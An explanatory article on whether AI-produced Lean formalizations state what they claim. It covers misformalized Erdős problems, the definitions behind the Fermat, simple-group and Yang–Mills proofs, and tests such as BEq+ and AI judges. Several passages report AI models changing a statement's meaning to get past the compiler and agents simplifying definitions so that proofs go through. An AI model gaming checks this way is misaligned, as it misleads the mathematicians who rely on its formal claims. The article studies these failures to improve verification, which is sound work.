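Nielsen also wrote both objections in Lean, and they compiled without `sorry`. If Lean's logic is consistent, it can't prove both that a group has a property and that the same group lacks it. So Nielsen's code and OpenAI's code must be about different groups or different definitions. Since the specialists confirm that OpenAI's groups have both properties, the mismatch is presumably in Nielsen's version. Someone who knew only that Lean had accepted both would have had no way to choose between them.

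The correction spread more slowly than the accusation. 梦晨 wrote in a headline that a mathematician had rejected OpenAI's result in 24 hours, and people were still sharing Nielsen's abstract on social media in mid-September, after the specialist paper had appeared.

### Why bad statements turn up so often among solved problems

Misformalizations can be rare in a collection and still account for most of what a prover solves. As an invented example, suppose someone runs a prover on 1,000 open problems in Lean, of which 950 are stated faithfully and 50 are misstated in a way that makes them easy. If the prover solves 80% of the easy ones, it produces 40 worthless solutions. The table shows how the share of solutions that are worthless depends on the prover's success rate on the faithfully stated problems.

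| Success rate on the 950 real problems | Real solutions | Worthless solutions | Total | Share that is worthless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 19 | 40 | 59 | 68% |
| 10% | 95 | 40 | 135 | 30% |
| 40% | 380 | 40 | 420 | 10% |

A randomly chosen problem has a 5% chance of being bad, but a problem that the weakest prover has solved has a 68% chance. This is because the prover tends to solve the easy problems, and a statement that has lost part of its content is often easy. Solutions to bad problems outnumber solutions to real ones until the prover can solve about 4% of the real problems.

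The situation in late 2025 was probably close to the first row. Bloom wrote at the time that for almost all of the Erdős problems, AI could neither find a solution nor say anything new. A sudden short proof was therefore a reason to suspect the statement, and Buzzard was right to ask about it first. Provers have improved a great deal since then, so a solution announced today is much more likely to be real.

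Better provers do not reduce the number of worthless solutions. It stays at 40 in every row, and would rise to 50 if the prover solved all the easy problems. Finding the 40 bad statements also takes more work, because someone has to read 420 statements with the strong prover, compared with 59 with the weak one. About nine out of ten of those 420 are fine, and people stop paying attention in tasks like that.

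The same filter affects problems with faithful statements. Bloom pointed out that many Erdős problems may have stayed open for decades because nobody had seriously tried them. A prover will solve these first too. The solutions are real, but "open for 30 years" makes the problems sound harder than they were.

One remedy is to choose the problems before anyone knows which ones a prover can solve. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, uses 68 Erdős problems that Bloom selected as the hardest-looking and most interesting of those open in August 2026. Each problem had to be one whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human produced it. Bloom estimates that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

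Joseph Myers suggested another remedy in the thread about problem 124. Someone could run a prover on everything in *Formal Conjectures* as of a given date and publish all the results, including the failures and every statement that turned out to be misformalized. Readers would then know the total number of attempts, which they need to judge how surprising a success is.

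## How much must be read to know what a theorem says

Someone has to read the statements in a collection like *Formal Conjectures* to find the misformalized ones, and the theorem itself is often the shortest part to read. As Pollack pointed out, the reader also has to check every definition that the theorem uses, directly or indirectly. The reader can stop at definitions they already trust, which in practice are nearly always mathlib's.

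Min, He and colleagues (2026), in *Theory-Level Autoformalization*, picture a formal theory as a tower, with school geometry as the example. The bottom layer contains points, basic relations (such as two points lying on the same side of a line) and the axioms that govern them. The second layer uses these to define angles and triangles. The third contains notation, lemmas and tactics, and the top layer contains the theorems. To know what a theorem says, a reader has to read the bottom two layers and the notation, but not the lemmas.

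The amount of reading has little to do with the length of the proof:

| Theorem | Lean code to trust beyond mathlib | Lines of proof |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | The one-line statement | 13.4 million |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 lines, among 250,000 imported | 43.1 million |
| Hodge conjecture | Over 10,000 lines | None, only a statement |

The Hodge figure includes all the code the statement relies on. Some of that code may be lemmas a reader could skip, so the figure isn't strictly comparable with the 5,600.

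### One line for Fermat, thousands for simple groups

Anyone who knows that ℕ includes 0 can read mathlib's statement of Fermat's Last Theorem in a minute. The proof by Anthropic's agents uses far more advanced objects, including deformations of Galois representations, but a reader can ignore them. According to Xena Project's *FLT* (2026), the proof's main argument works only for prime exponents from 17 upward, and an older formalization covers the smaller odd primes. A reader can ignore this too, because the final statement covers every exponent from 3 upward and the kernel would have rejected a proof with a gap.

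Running the check was much harder than reading the statement. Buzzard writes in the November Xena post that Anthropic asked for an outside look at the code. AI-generated code could in theory delete files, so Buzzard tried to compile it in a sandbox, and very quickly ran out of memory. Buzzard told Anthropic that no claims about the proof were possible until the code compiled. Anthropic then lent Buzzard a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, where the proof took nearly 20 times as long to compile as mathlib and passed comparator.

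The classification of finite simple groups is hard to read and to run. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and the simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem says that every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, the "sporadic" groups. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents to produce a complete Lean proof in 24 days.

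The formal statement needs a definition of every family and every exception, and mathlib lacks most of the sporadic groups. The largest, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements, too many to define it by writing out a multiplication table. Robert Griess's 1980 construction of it, from an algebra with 196,884 dimensions, was a major achievement.

Axiom's statement is in Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library, in a file that imports over 900 others. Buzzard estimates that the crucial definitions take up about 5,600 lines. At a minute a line, they would take more than two working weeks to read, and the reader first has to find them among the 250,000 lines. In Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, an experimental collection of AI-formalized research papers, readers can find definitions by clicking through from a statement, but the collection carries a warning that people still have to verify that the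 statements are faithful. As of mid-November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked Tau Ceti's sporadic groups carefully.

Even stating the Hodge conjecture formally takes a lot of code. The conjecture is, roughly, that certain classes attached to a geometric space, called Hodge classes, all come from smaller spaces inside it that polynomial equations describe. Mathlib does not yet have the "cycle class map", which takes such a smaller space to its class, so a proposed addition to *Formal Conjectures* builds it and much else from scratch. A mistake in that code could change the meaning of the statement. For example, if it made zero the only Hodge class, the formal statement would be trivially true.

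### What the Yang–Mills committee checked

Experts have gone through the definitions behind at least one major AI result. In October OpenAI announced a Lean proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a mathematical object in four dimensions. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem. A committee of five experts, chaired by David Gross, reviewed the proof. Another member, Arthur Jaffe, had co-written the official description of the prize problem, so he could say first-hand what the intended statement was.

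On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements in the Lean code matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the formalization agreed with the informal treatment.

In their statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues write that the theorem OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's construction passed them.

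The statement doesn't specify what was missing, but such a theorem could be too weak because much simpler theories, in which particles never interact, also satisfy the usual general axioms for a quantum field theory. Proving that some theory satisfies those axioms would not establish anything about Yang–Mills in particular, so the formal statement needs further conditions that tie the theory to Yang–Mills.

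The committee writes that for a problem like this, a computer settles whether the proof is valid, and the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". It withheld the material while it worked on that question, which frustrated many mathematicians. On 9 November it announced that it was putting the proof on GitHub, according to Lausson (2026), *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*. The 1,147 pages of written argument stayed unpublished for longer, according to Lausson (2026), *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*.

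On 25 November the committee released everything it still had, marked as unassessed. It still thinks a short, fixed delay is worthwhile, so that a proof can come out with an account of what it does and doesn't establish, but it wants the physics community to set that policy. The weak first theorem is a good argument for such a delay, because Lean would have accepted the proof on the first day and almost nobody outside the committee could have spotted the problem.

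### Ways to check a statement

Buzzard's Xena post gives four questions to ask about any Lean code that comes with a claim, which Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* also quotes in full:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal statement?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

A big enough computer can answer the second question, and comparator and extra kernels deal with most of the third and fourth. Only the first needs a person who understands the mathematics, and several methods make that person's job easier.

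A separate statement file, like the challenge file comparator uses, helps even readers who don't run comparator, because it shows exactly which statement to read. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a December 2025 discussion on the Lean community's chat, Rute called for such files for many open problems, ideally importing only mathlib. Existing collections fell short of this. Joseph Myers pointed out that *Formal Conjectures* had over 4,000 lines of its own supporting files, which a reader would also have to trust.

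Timothy Chow added that this works much better for a famous conjecture than for an ordinary lemma in a preprint. Many people will look at a file that states the Riemann hypothesis, and Elliot Glazer thought people had already scrutinized mathlib's version thoroughly. A referee who has to check an obscure lemma against its Lean version doesn't have the help of all those readers, even if the author cooperates.

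**Test lemmas.** Instead of only reading a definition, one can prove simple facts about it that ought to be true. Here is a definition of odd numbers with three tests:

```lean
def MyOdd (n : ℕ) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1

example : MyOdd 3 := ⟨1, rfl⟩
example : ¬ MyOdd 4 := by rintro ⟨k, h⟩; omega
example (n : ℕ) : MyOdd n ↔ n % 2 = 1 :=
  ⟨fun ⟨k, h⟩ => by omega, fun h => ⟨n / 2, by omega⟩⟩
```

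The first two tests check that 3 is odd and 4 is not. They would catch 2k written in place of 2k + 1, but a definition true only of 3 would pass both. The third checks that a number is odd exactly when it leaves remainder 1 on division by 2. This fully determines which numbers count as odd, so a reader who trusts `%` can read the test instead of the definition.

Even a weak test can catch a faulty definition. *Formal Conjectures* contained a definition of polynomials with only odd coefficients that no polynomial satisfied. Testing whether x + 1 satisfied it would have revealed the error.

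Myers observed that it takes fewer lemmas to show that a definition means the right thing than to make it convenient for proving significant results. A reader who only wants to understand a statement needs only the smaller set. Tests of a definition matter most where the mathematics is new and few people can judge the definition by reading it. The Liquid Tensor Experiment, a Lean formalization of a theorem by Peter Scholze, was such a case. Min and colleagues note that the team had to formalize substantial portions of "condensed mathematics", a recent theory, before it could state the theorem.

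For the sporadic groups, the natural tests are whether each group is simple and has the right number of elements. Höhn (2026), in *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, proves both for 15 of the 26 and also covers eight of the infinite families. These tests are strong because different finite simple groups seldom have the same size. Two of the families contain different groups of equal size, and Höhn tells these apart by counting types of involutions, which are symmetries that cancel themselves when applied twice.

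**Two independent formalizations.** If two teams define the same object separately and then prove in Lean that their definitions agree, a mistake can survive only if both teams made it. An isomorphism between Höhn's version of a sporadic group and Axiom's would be good evidence for both versions, because it matches their elements and operations exactly. This check can't cover the 11 sporadic groups missing from Höhn's atlas, which include the Monster.

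The comparison has to cover the definitions as well as the finished theorems, because any two true theorems are logically equivalent. The two teams also have to be independent. If both copy a misprint from the same journal article, or use the same AI model with the same blind spot, their definitions can agree and both be wrong.

**Library review.** When reviewers accept a definition into mathlib, later readers can rely on it without checking it from scratch. This is one reason Buzzard is continuing a separate, human-led formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem. That project is adding basic objects of modern number theory to mathlib, so future statements about them will need less extra code. Lean's *Problems*, the catalog for a benchmark of hard problems, selects problems that can mostly be stated with existing mathlib definitions.

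People also find errors in formal statements and definitions by using them. Min and colleagues report that people found and fixed at least 58 errors among PutnamBench's 672 Lean statements after its release. Definitions that nobody reuses don't get this benefit, and AI-generated code often goes unused. Avigad and colleagues give the example of Math Inc.'s formalization of Maryna Viazovska's results on packing spheres in higher dimensions. The human team already working on the 8-dimensional case discarded that formalization.

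### When a proof is evidence that the statement is right

Buzzard writes that "by far the strongest evidence" for Axiom's statement of the classification is that Axiom's code proves it. But the altered version of Goldbach's conjecture also had a proof, and only because it was misstated, so whether the argument works depends on which mistakes a proof would rule out. In the Fermat example, a proof would rule out the version that doesn't exclude zero, because that version is false, but not the version that covers only cubes, which is true.

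The classification holds up well by this standard. Mathematicians have constructed all 26 sporadic groups, and know that they are simple, differ from one another, and don't belong to the infinite families. If Axiom's definition of the Monster described some other group, the list would be missing a finite simple group, the true Monster, unless another entry happened to cover it. The theorem would then be false and could not be proved.

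If the infinite families are right and each of the other 26 definitions describes exactly one group, those definitions have to cover 26 different sporadic groups. Each definition must then describe a different sporadic group, and the worst remaining mistake is that two groups have each other's names.

This argument does not rule out an entry that is too broad. If one of the families accidentally included every finite group, the theorem would be trivially true, and Lean would still accept it. A reader who accepts the argument can therefore focus on whether any entry is too broad, which is less work than checking every detail of 5,600 lines.

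Axiom's experience gives some reassurance. The work found 34 noteworthy places where the published record needed repair, the most substantial involving the Unbalanced Group Theorem. The agents were clearly dealing with the real mathematics, at least in the middle of the proof. But Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the agents started from a blueprint that followed the original proof. Agents working through a blueprint could miss a shortcut, so the length of their proof doesn't show that there is no short one. It would be worth giving a strong prover only the statement, to see whether it finds a short proof.

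The Yang–Mills theorem has the opposite logical form. It is a claim that something with certain properties exists, so leaving out a property makes it easier to prove. OpenAI's first version had a valid proof but was too weak. A proof of an existence theorem is poor evidence that the list of required properties is complete.

It also matters whether people already believed the theorem. Buzzard was 99.9% sure of Fermat's Last Theorem before Anthropic's proof, so a faithful statement of it was likely to be provable. We have no such assurance about open problems, as the Erdős cases showed.

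Readers should also check who could change the definitions during the proof. If people fixed them beforehand, any errors are accidents, and an accident will often make a precise theorem false. But when the agents writing the proof can also edit the definitions, the surviving errors tend to be ones that make proofs easier, as when Meta's agents oversimplified manifolds. A successful proof is then very weak evidence that the statement is faithful.

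The code for the Hodge conjecture has none of this support, so people need to read its 10,000 lines more carefully than a similar amount of code underlying a proved theorem.

### What the reading costs

*LEAN-GAP* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes an ongoing project to formalize the exercises in Dummit and Foote's *Abstract Algebra*, a graduate textbook. It reports that scanning the book and translating it into Lean needed little human effort once the software was in place, and that checking whether the translations were faithful took the most time. The checkers were advanced graduate students and mathematicians with PhDs, and the material was standard.

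At least two people check each exercise. A contributor rewrites it as a self-contained theorem, adding any assumptions the textbook made earlier in the chapter, and writes a matching Lean statement. After a program confirms that the statement compiles, a second person compares the two versions, and the two people settle any disagreement before the exercise is added. An exercise may go through the same review again if a mathlib definition changes.

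The book has 1,966 exercises. An AI agent produced Lean code that compiled, at least in part, for 1,877 of them. By the time of the paper, people had approved 430, or about 22% of all the exercises. Some of the rest will be slow to approve for reasons unrelated to reading speed. For instance, a few exercises ask for the construction of a regular 17-sided polygon, and someone would first have to define straightedge-and-compass constructions properly in Lean.

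Research papers have this problem far more often. Buzzard had a team of postdoctoral researchers for the 50 theorem statements from the *Annals of Mathematics* that Browning and colleagues translated by hand. The funder's page for the project, Renaissance Philanthropy's *A Dataset of Modern Formalized Theorem Statements*, describes a goal of hundreds of statements from top journals. The Xena Project's *The Annals Challenge* says the 50 cover about 20% of the papers the *Annals* has published since 2020, and that the team had to write many new definitions and get them into mathlib.

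Buzzard calls getting anywhere near 100% a formidable challenge. The main theorem of an *Annals* paper may mention the Fukaya category of a symplectic manifold, or cuspidal automorphic representations, and someone has to define these in Lean before anyone can state the theorem. The remaining 80% will probably take more work per paper than the first 20%, since a team free to choose its papers has good reason to start with those that mathlib nearly covers.

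AI agents can write the missing definitions too, and are getting better at it. In AutoformBench, Cabannes found that the success of leading models depended less on the branch of mathematics than on whether they could build the definitions and lemmas that the library lacked. The definitions that agents add in that benchmark are used only in the proofs. When agents write definitions used in the theorem statement, as in Tau Ceti, each new definition adds to what a person has to read.

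## Automatic tests of whether a statement is faithful

Reading formal statements takes so long that researchers have looked for programs to do some of it. No program can certify that a statement is faithful, but people can use a test that is usually right to decide which statements to read first.

| Test | Input | Output | Blind spot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type-checking | The Lean statement | Accepted, or an error message | Any well-formed statement with the wrong meaning |
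| Static checkers | The Lean statement | Warnings, sometimes with a proof that something is wrong | Differences from the original text |
| Proof of equivalence | The Lean statement and a trusted Lean version | Equivalent, or no result | Errors in the trusted version |
| Back-translation | The Lean statement, then two texts in ordinary language | Match or mismatch | Errors that the back-translation silently corrects |
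| Trained scorer | The original text and the Lean statement | A number | Kinds of error missing from its training data |
| AI judge | The original text and the Lean statement | A verdict or a grade | Misreadings that it shares with the translator |

### Type-checking

The easiest test is to compile the statement. Lean reports an error if the code uses a definition that doesn't exist or applies an operation to the wrong kind of object.

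In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how many bad translations still compile. They had eight AI systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. The most successful was an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could search mathlib and read Lean's error messages. Its code compiled for 198 statements, and two AI judges accepted 131 of those. Human reviewers read the other 67 and confirmed that 54 were mistranslations.

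One of the 54 concerns a nonempty set of real matrices that is closed under products and inverses. The textbook says such a set contains the identity matrix. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as 0, so the set containing only the zero matrix satisfies the Lean hypotheses but doesn't contain the identity.

Error messages helped the agent but made compiling a weaker sign of success. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 statements that compiled, and the judges rejected 9 of them (17%). With error messages alone, it produced 203, and the judges rejected 76 (37%). A model can get its code past the compiler by changing what the code means. A high number of steps is a useful warning sign. Among runs with error messages, the judges accepted 82.9% of the results that took one or two steps and 11.5% of those that took 19 to 24.

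### Static checkers

The static checkers that Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran on benchmarks also look only at the Lean code. To test whether the b in a/b can be zero, a checker looks for the hypothesis b ≠ 0, then tries to prove it by simplification and basic arithmetic. If the statement assumes 0 < b, the proof succeeds and the checker reports nothing. The search for counterexamples tries small values, such as the integers from −10 to 10, and the search for contradictions catches pairs of hypotheses such as x < 0 and x > 0.

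A warning that b might be zero is much weaker evidence than a counterexample or a contradiction, because b may be nonzero for a reason the checker can't find. Across all checks of this kind, the automatic tactics prove only about 60% of the conditions that hold. They can miss a condition built into a type, for example when b's type is the positive real numbers.

To remove false warnings, the team showed each warning and the surrounding code to a language model. GPT-5.2 was right on 81.8% of the 55 warnings that the team had labelled by hand, only a little better than the 76% it would have scored by treating every warning as real. On ProverBench, the filter cut the number of warnings from 427 to 277. The team reports that it kept every known real problem, which is hard to reconcile with the labelled test, where the same model dismissed seven real problems.

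### Proving equivalence to a reference

If someone has a trusted Lean statement of the same problem, a program can try to prove that the new statement is equivalent to it. Proving ordinary logical equivalence doesn't show that the two statements mean the same thing, because if both are true theorems, a program could do it by proving each one separately.

A test called BEq avoids this by requiring each proof to use the other statement. Statements S and T pass if Lean accepts a proof of T that uses S and a proof of S that uses T. The program first runs `exact?`, a tactic that searches for a single lemma that finishes the proof, and then uses a language model to generate longer proofs.

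Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*, an early version of the paper that introduced ProofNet#, replaced the language model with fixed procedures. Their simpler test, BEq_L, uses only `exact?` and lets it cite nothing except the other statement. The stronger test, BEq+, tries up to three ways of proving T from S:

1. Run `exact?` as in BEq_L.
2. Match the conclusion of S to the conclusion of T, then use standard tactics to derive the hypotheses of S from those of T.
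3. Prove the conclusion of S as an intermediate fact, then use that fact to prove T.

BEq+ then does the same with S and T exchanged. The two statements pass if and only if at least one of the three methods succeeds in each direction. The misstated version of Goldbach's conjecture would fail against a correct one, because no short proof leads from "at least n" to "exactly n".

To measure these tests, the team released ProofNetVerif, a set of 3,752 AI translations of ProofNet exercises. People had judged 1,142 of them faithful and 2,610 unfaithful. BEq+ had a precision of 98.0%, which is the share of passing translations that people had judged faithful. Its recall was 48.3%, which is the share of faithful translations that passed. These percentages correspond to roughly the following counts:

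| | Faithful according to people | Unfaithful according to people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passed BEq+ | 552 | 11 |
| Did not pass | 590 | 2,599 |

BEq+ agreed with the human labels on about 84% of the translations. A test that rejected every translation would have agreed on 70%. BEq_L made no false matches, but its recall was only 30.9%.

Passing BEq+ is strong evidence that a translation matches the reference, but a failure may only mean that the proof search was too weak. *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization* (Feng, Lou and Sharma, 2026) gives an example about an equation with infinitely many solutions among the quaternions, a four-dimensional number system. In one translation, the set of solutions is infinite, and in the other, each natural number can be assigned a different solution. These mean the same thing, but BEq+ couldn't prove they were equivalent.

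BEq+ works better for ranking translation systems. Across 65 combinations of model and method, its scores correlated with human scores at 0.974, compared with 0.655 for the share of statements that compiled. It can still understate the gap between systems. With the best method that Poiroux and colleagues tested, people judged 45.1% of GPT-4o's translations correct and 12.0% of those from Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model. Their BEq+ scores were 23.4% and 9.2%.

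### When the reference is wrong

Even corrected benchmarks still contain wrong references, which make faithful translations fail. In *The Signal-Coverage Matrix*, Dai, Yan and Lin (2026) found two in ProofNet#. One is for an exercise that asks for a proof that 1/2 + 1/3 + ⋯ + 1/n is not an integer. The reference adds n copies of 1/(n + 2), which gives n/(n + 2). For positive n, this sum is between 0 and 1, so it is obviously not an integer. For n = 0, the sum is 0, which is an integer, so the reference statement is false.

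The other exercise is to prove that a polynomial p is a zero divisor exactly when some nonzero constant b satisfies b·p = 0. In the reference, "p is a zero divisor" is written as "p divides 0", which is true of every polynomial.

A translation can also match the reference because both contain the same error. Suppose the reference statement of Fermat's Last Theorem fails to exclude zero, and so does the AI translation. Each statement then follows immediately from the other, so BEq+ reports a match. *Ground False* calls this "coincidental agreement", but the two errors can have the same cause. People and AI systems both forget to exclude zero because the textbook doesn't mention it.

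### Back-translation and trained scorers

For new mathematics there is usually no reference, so a test has to compare the Lean code with the original text. In back-translation, a language model sees only the Lean statement and describes it in ordinary language. A person or a second model then compares the description with the original. The person doesn't need to know Lean. Poiroux and colleagues note that language models are better at translating Lean into words than the reverse.

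The model may describe the intended theorem instead of the one actually stated. The misstated Goldbach theorem was named `goldbach`, and a model could easily describe it as "every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes". The comparison would then find a perfect match. Removing names and comments first should help, though a model may recognize a famous problem from its formulas alone.

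A trained scorer, such as FormalAlign, learns from matching and mismatched pairs of texts and formal statements. It gives each new pair a score, and the user chooses a cutoff for accepting pairs. The score doesn't show which part of the statement is wrong, and a scorer is likely to do badly on errors unlike those in its training data.

Zhang and colleagues tested neither of these methods, but they did test LeanScorer, which also applies a cutoff to a score but gets the score from a general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V3. LeanScorer agreed with the majority of human reviewers on 45 of 59 translations by Harmonic's Aristotle. The majority agreed with 36 of its 39 acceptances but only 9 of its 20 rejections.

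### AI judges

The most flexible test is to ask a general-purpose language model whether the text and the code mean the same thing. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) gives the model the original text, the Lean code and a note on whether the code compiled, and instructs it to ignore the proof and compare only the claims. The model returns a grade from 0 to 10, and a translation passes if it compiles and scores at least 9.

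Ammanamanchi and colleagues used judges to search for faults in 92 benchmark problems. They asked about six types of fault separately for each problem, which gave 552 yes-or-no answers. GPT-5.2 had a recall of 0.91, which here means it found 91% of the real faults, and a precision of 0.24, which means 24% of the faults it reported were real. **For every 100 real faults, it would catch 91 and raise about 288 false alarms**, so a person would have to check about 379 reports to find the 91 real faults.

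Some of the false alarms may point to real problems. If a judge reports a wrong definition as a missing condition, that counts as a false alarm. On the other hand, the team chose problems with known faults, and by the published figures about 15% of the answers should have been "yes". If the correct answer were "yes" only 5% of the time, the same judge's precision would be about 8%.

For each type of fault, the paper gives only an F1 score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect judge. GPT-5.2 did best on wrong definitions (0.54) and missing or extra conditions (0.48). It did worst on errors in the original problem text (0.10) and mistranslated logic, such as contradictory hypotheses (0.15). A low F1 can come from false alarms as well as misses, but without extended reasoning GPT-5.2 scored 0.00 on errors in the problem text, which means it caught none of them, so these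 are probably the faults it misses most.

The judges in *Beyond Compilation* did much better at the simpler task of accepting or rejecting a whole translation. A translation was accepted if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored it at least 9. The results matched the human majority's decision on 54 of the 59 Aristotle translations (92%). Any two human reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of them, so the judges did about as well as another person would have.

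### Newer models as translators and judges

Zhang and colleagues had two models newer than GPT-5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each translate the same 227 statements. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, rejected 54 of the translations that compiled. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then reviewed the rejections and classified only 4 as translation errors. They attributed 32 to mistakes by the judge, 11 to defects in the source statements, and 7 to both. These results call for a little caution because Opus was reviewing some of its own work. But GPT-5.2 gave different grades to the translations in nine pairs that Lean proved equivalent, so at least some of its grades were wrong.

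A judge's rejections become less reliable as translators improve, even if the judge doesn't change. Suppose a judge rejects 90% of wrong translations and 10% of right ones, and it sees 1,000 translations:

| Wrong translations | Rejected and wrong | Rejected but right | Share of rejections that are real errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 270 | 70 | 79% |
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |

One of the four errors shows what a strong translator still gets wrong. The statement was meant to count the different groups with n elements, but Opus wrote it so that Lean compared every group using the same default multiplication. All the groups therefore counted as the same one, giving a count of 1 for n = 4 when it should be 2.

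Newer models are also better judges. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* tested eight models on 460 statements, along with the textbook passages and Lean definitions needed to understand them. The models had to match each phrase of the text to the corresponding code and mark every mismatch. GPT-6 Astra's overall verdicts were 93.1% accurate, averaged over faithful and unfaithful statements.

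Astra was much worse at finding every defect. It did so in only 34.3% of the unfaithful statements, and in 4.5% of those with two or more defects. This is partly due to the scoring, which counts one mark covering two neighbouring defects as finding only one. Still, a statement may remain unfaithful after someone repairs every defect Astra lists. Asking again doesn't help much either, since on average the models missed nearly two thirds of the defects even when three attempts were combined.

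The same paper removed the surrounding text from 85 statements whose meaning depended on it, so the correct answer was that the Lean version's faithfulness couldn't be determined. Astra gave this answer only 28.2% of the time. Otherwise it gave a definite verdict, usually by supplying an assumption of its own. When the missing text was available, it judged both possible readings correctly in 96.9% of cases. Astra can therefore apply an assumption correctly but often fails to detect that it is making one.

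### Whether judges share the translator's mistakes

The translator and the judge both have to fill in details missing from the informal statement. If both assume that a vector space is complex when the textbook also allows real ones, the judge will accept the error. This probably happens most often when the same model does both jobs.

A direct test of whether a judge favors its own model would compare how often it accepts wrong translations from that model and from others. The figures in *Beyond Compilation* allow a rough comparison, because GPT-5.2 was both one of the two judges and the model behind the agent. A human expert checked 70 of the agent's translations that both judges had accepted and found 3 wrong. At that rate, about 6 of the 131 accepted translations were wrong. Adding the 54 confirmed errors among the rejected translations gives about 60 errors, of which the judges missed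 about 10%. For Aristotle, another company's system, they missed 2 of 6 errors. These numbers are far too small to settle the question, but they give no sign that GPT-5.2 was more lenient with its own work.

There is better evidence that judges from different companies miss the same errors. Across all the systems, Gemini accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. In the sample that the expert checked, Gemini rejected only 2 of the 72 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, so it caught at most two of GPT-5.2's mistakes and repeated at least three. This may be because Gemini was generally the more lenient judge, rather than because the two shared a misreading, but in either case a second judge added little protection.

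A third judge, Claude Sonnet 5, disagreed more often. Across all versions of the agent, it graded 774 translations that the first two judges had accepted and rejected 62 of them. Some of these rejections will be mistakes, but people could feasibly read all 62 statements. For a library like Meta's, where AI judges did nearly all the checking, such disagreements would be a sensible place for human review to start.

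### How far each kind of error has fallen

Dai and colleagues separated type errors from errors of meaning. They had DeepSeek V4-Pro translate the 186 test exercises in ProofNet#, first in one attempt and then with up to three retries using Lean's error messages. Claude Opus 4.7 compared each result with the reference. If the code didn't compile, Opus judged whether it would be right once repaired to compile.

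| Result | One attempt | With retries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compiles, right meaning | 95 | 131 |
| Compiles, wrong meaning | 16 | 10 |
| Doesn't compile, right meaning | 61 | 41 |
| Doesn't compile, wrong meaning | 14 | 4 |

Type errors fell from 75 to 45 (40%), and errors of meaning in code that compiled fell from 16 to 10 (38%). Dai and colleagues describe the second count as flat, because a change that small could be chance. But with code that didn't compile included, errors of meaning fell from 30 to 14, so "flat" seems too pessimistic.

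The net figures combine fixed errors with new ones. Retries fixed 14 of the original 16 errors, leaving only the two exercises with bad references, but eight new errors appeared among the statements that compiled. Four of these statements already had the wrong meaning but hadn't compiled before, and the other four had been right until the model rewrote them.

In this experiment, the share of DeepSeek's compiling statements with the wrong meaning fell from 14% to 7%, whereas error messages raised the rejection rate for GPT-5.2's statements from 17% to 37%. The results may differ because GPT-5.2's code needed more correction to compile. Its code compiled 24% of the time on the first attempt, compared with 60% for DeepSeek's, and it could keep rewriting for twenty steps or more, while DeepSeek got at most three retries.

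The result also depends on the judge. When Opus judged the translations, retries raised the share of exercises with a correct, compiling translation from 51.1% to 70.4%. Under GTED, a program that compares the structure of two Lean expressions, the share was 44.1% with and without retries. GTED is probably too strict, since it gave a similarity of only 0.143 to two statements that differ in how they write the same type. But no human experts checked Opus's labels.

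The newest translators rarely make type errors. In one attempt at the 227 textbook statements, GPT-5.2 produced 173 translations that didn't compile, GPT-6 Astra 13 and Opus 5.5 9. It is less clear how much errors of meaning have declined, because nobody reviewed the 378 translations by Astra and Opus that GPT-5.2 accepted. Among the rejected translations, the reviewers found one such error by Astra and three by Opus.

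## When the theorem is right but the written proof is a different one

Even when a formal statement is faithful, its Lean proof can differ from the written proof published with it. The theorem is true, but the written proof may be a different valid argument or contain a mistake that the Lean proof avoids. A formal proof is faithful to a written one if it makes the same argument through the same intermediate claims, and Lean doesn't check this.

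### A wrong proof that turns into a correct one

Bastounis and colleagues show this with the theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The proof factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asserts that neither factor is negative. At x = 0, the polynomial equals 1 but the product equals −1, so the factorization is wrong.

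The correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). Astra found it, and its Lean proof compiled. The compiled proof shows that the theorem is true, but a student who took it as a sign that the original homework was right would be mistaken.

In another test, Astra was asked to translate a written proof and replaced it with a different one, even though the original was correct. The theorem is that if A is a symmetric matrix of real numbers, the diagonal entries of A² sum to at least 0. The written proof changes coordinates to make A diagonal, which turns the sum into a sum of squared eigenvalues. Astra's proof, which is arguably better, skips this step and adds up the products of each entry of A with its mirror image across the diagonal. The two entries are equal, so every product is a square. For a 2 × 2 matrix with a and d on the diagonal and b in the other two places, the sum is a² + 2b² + d².

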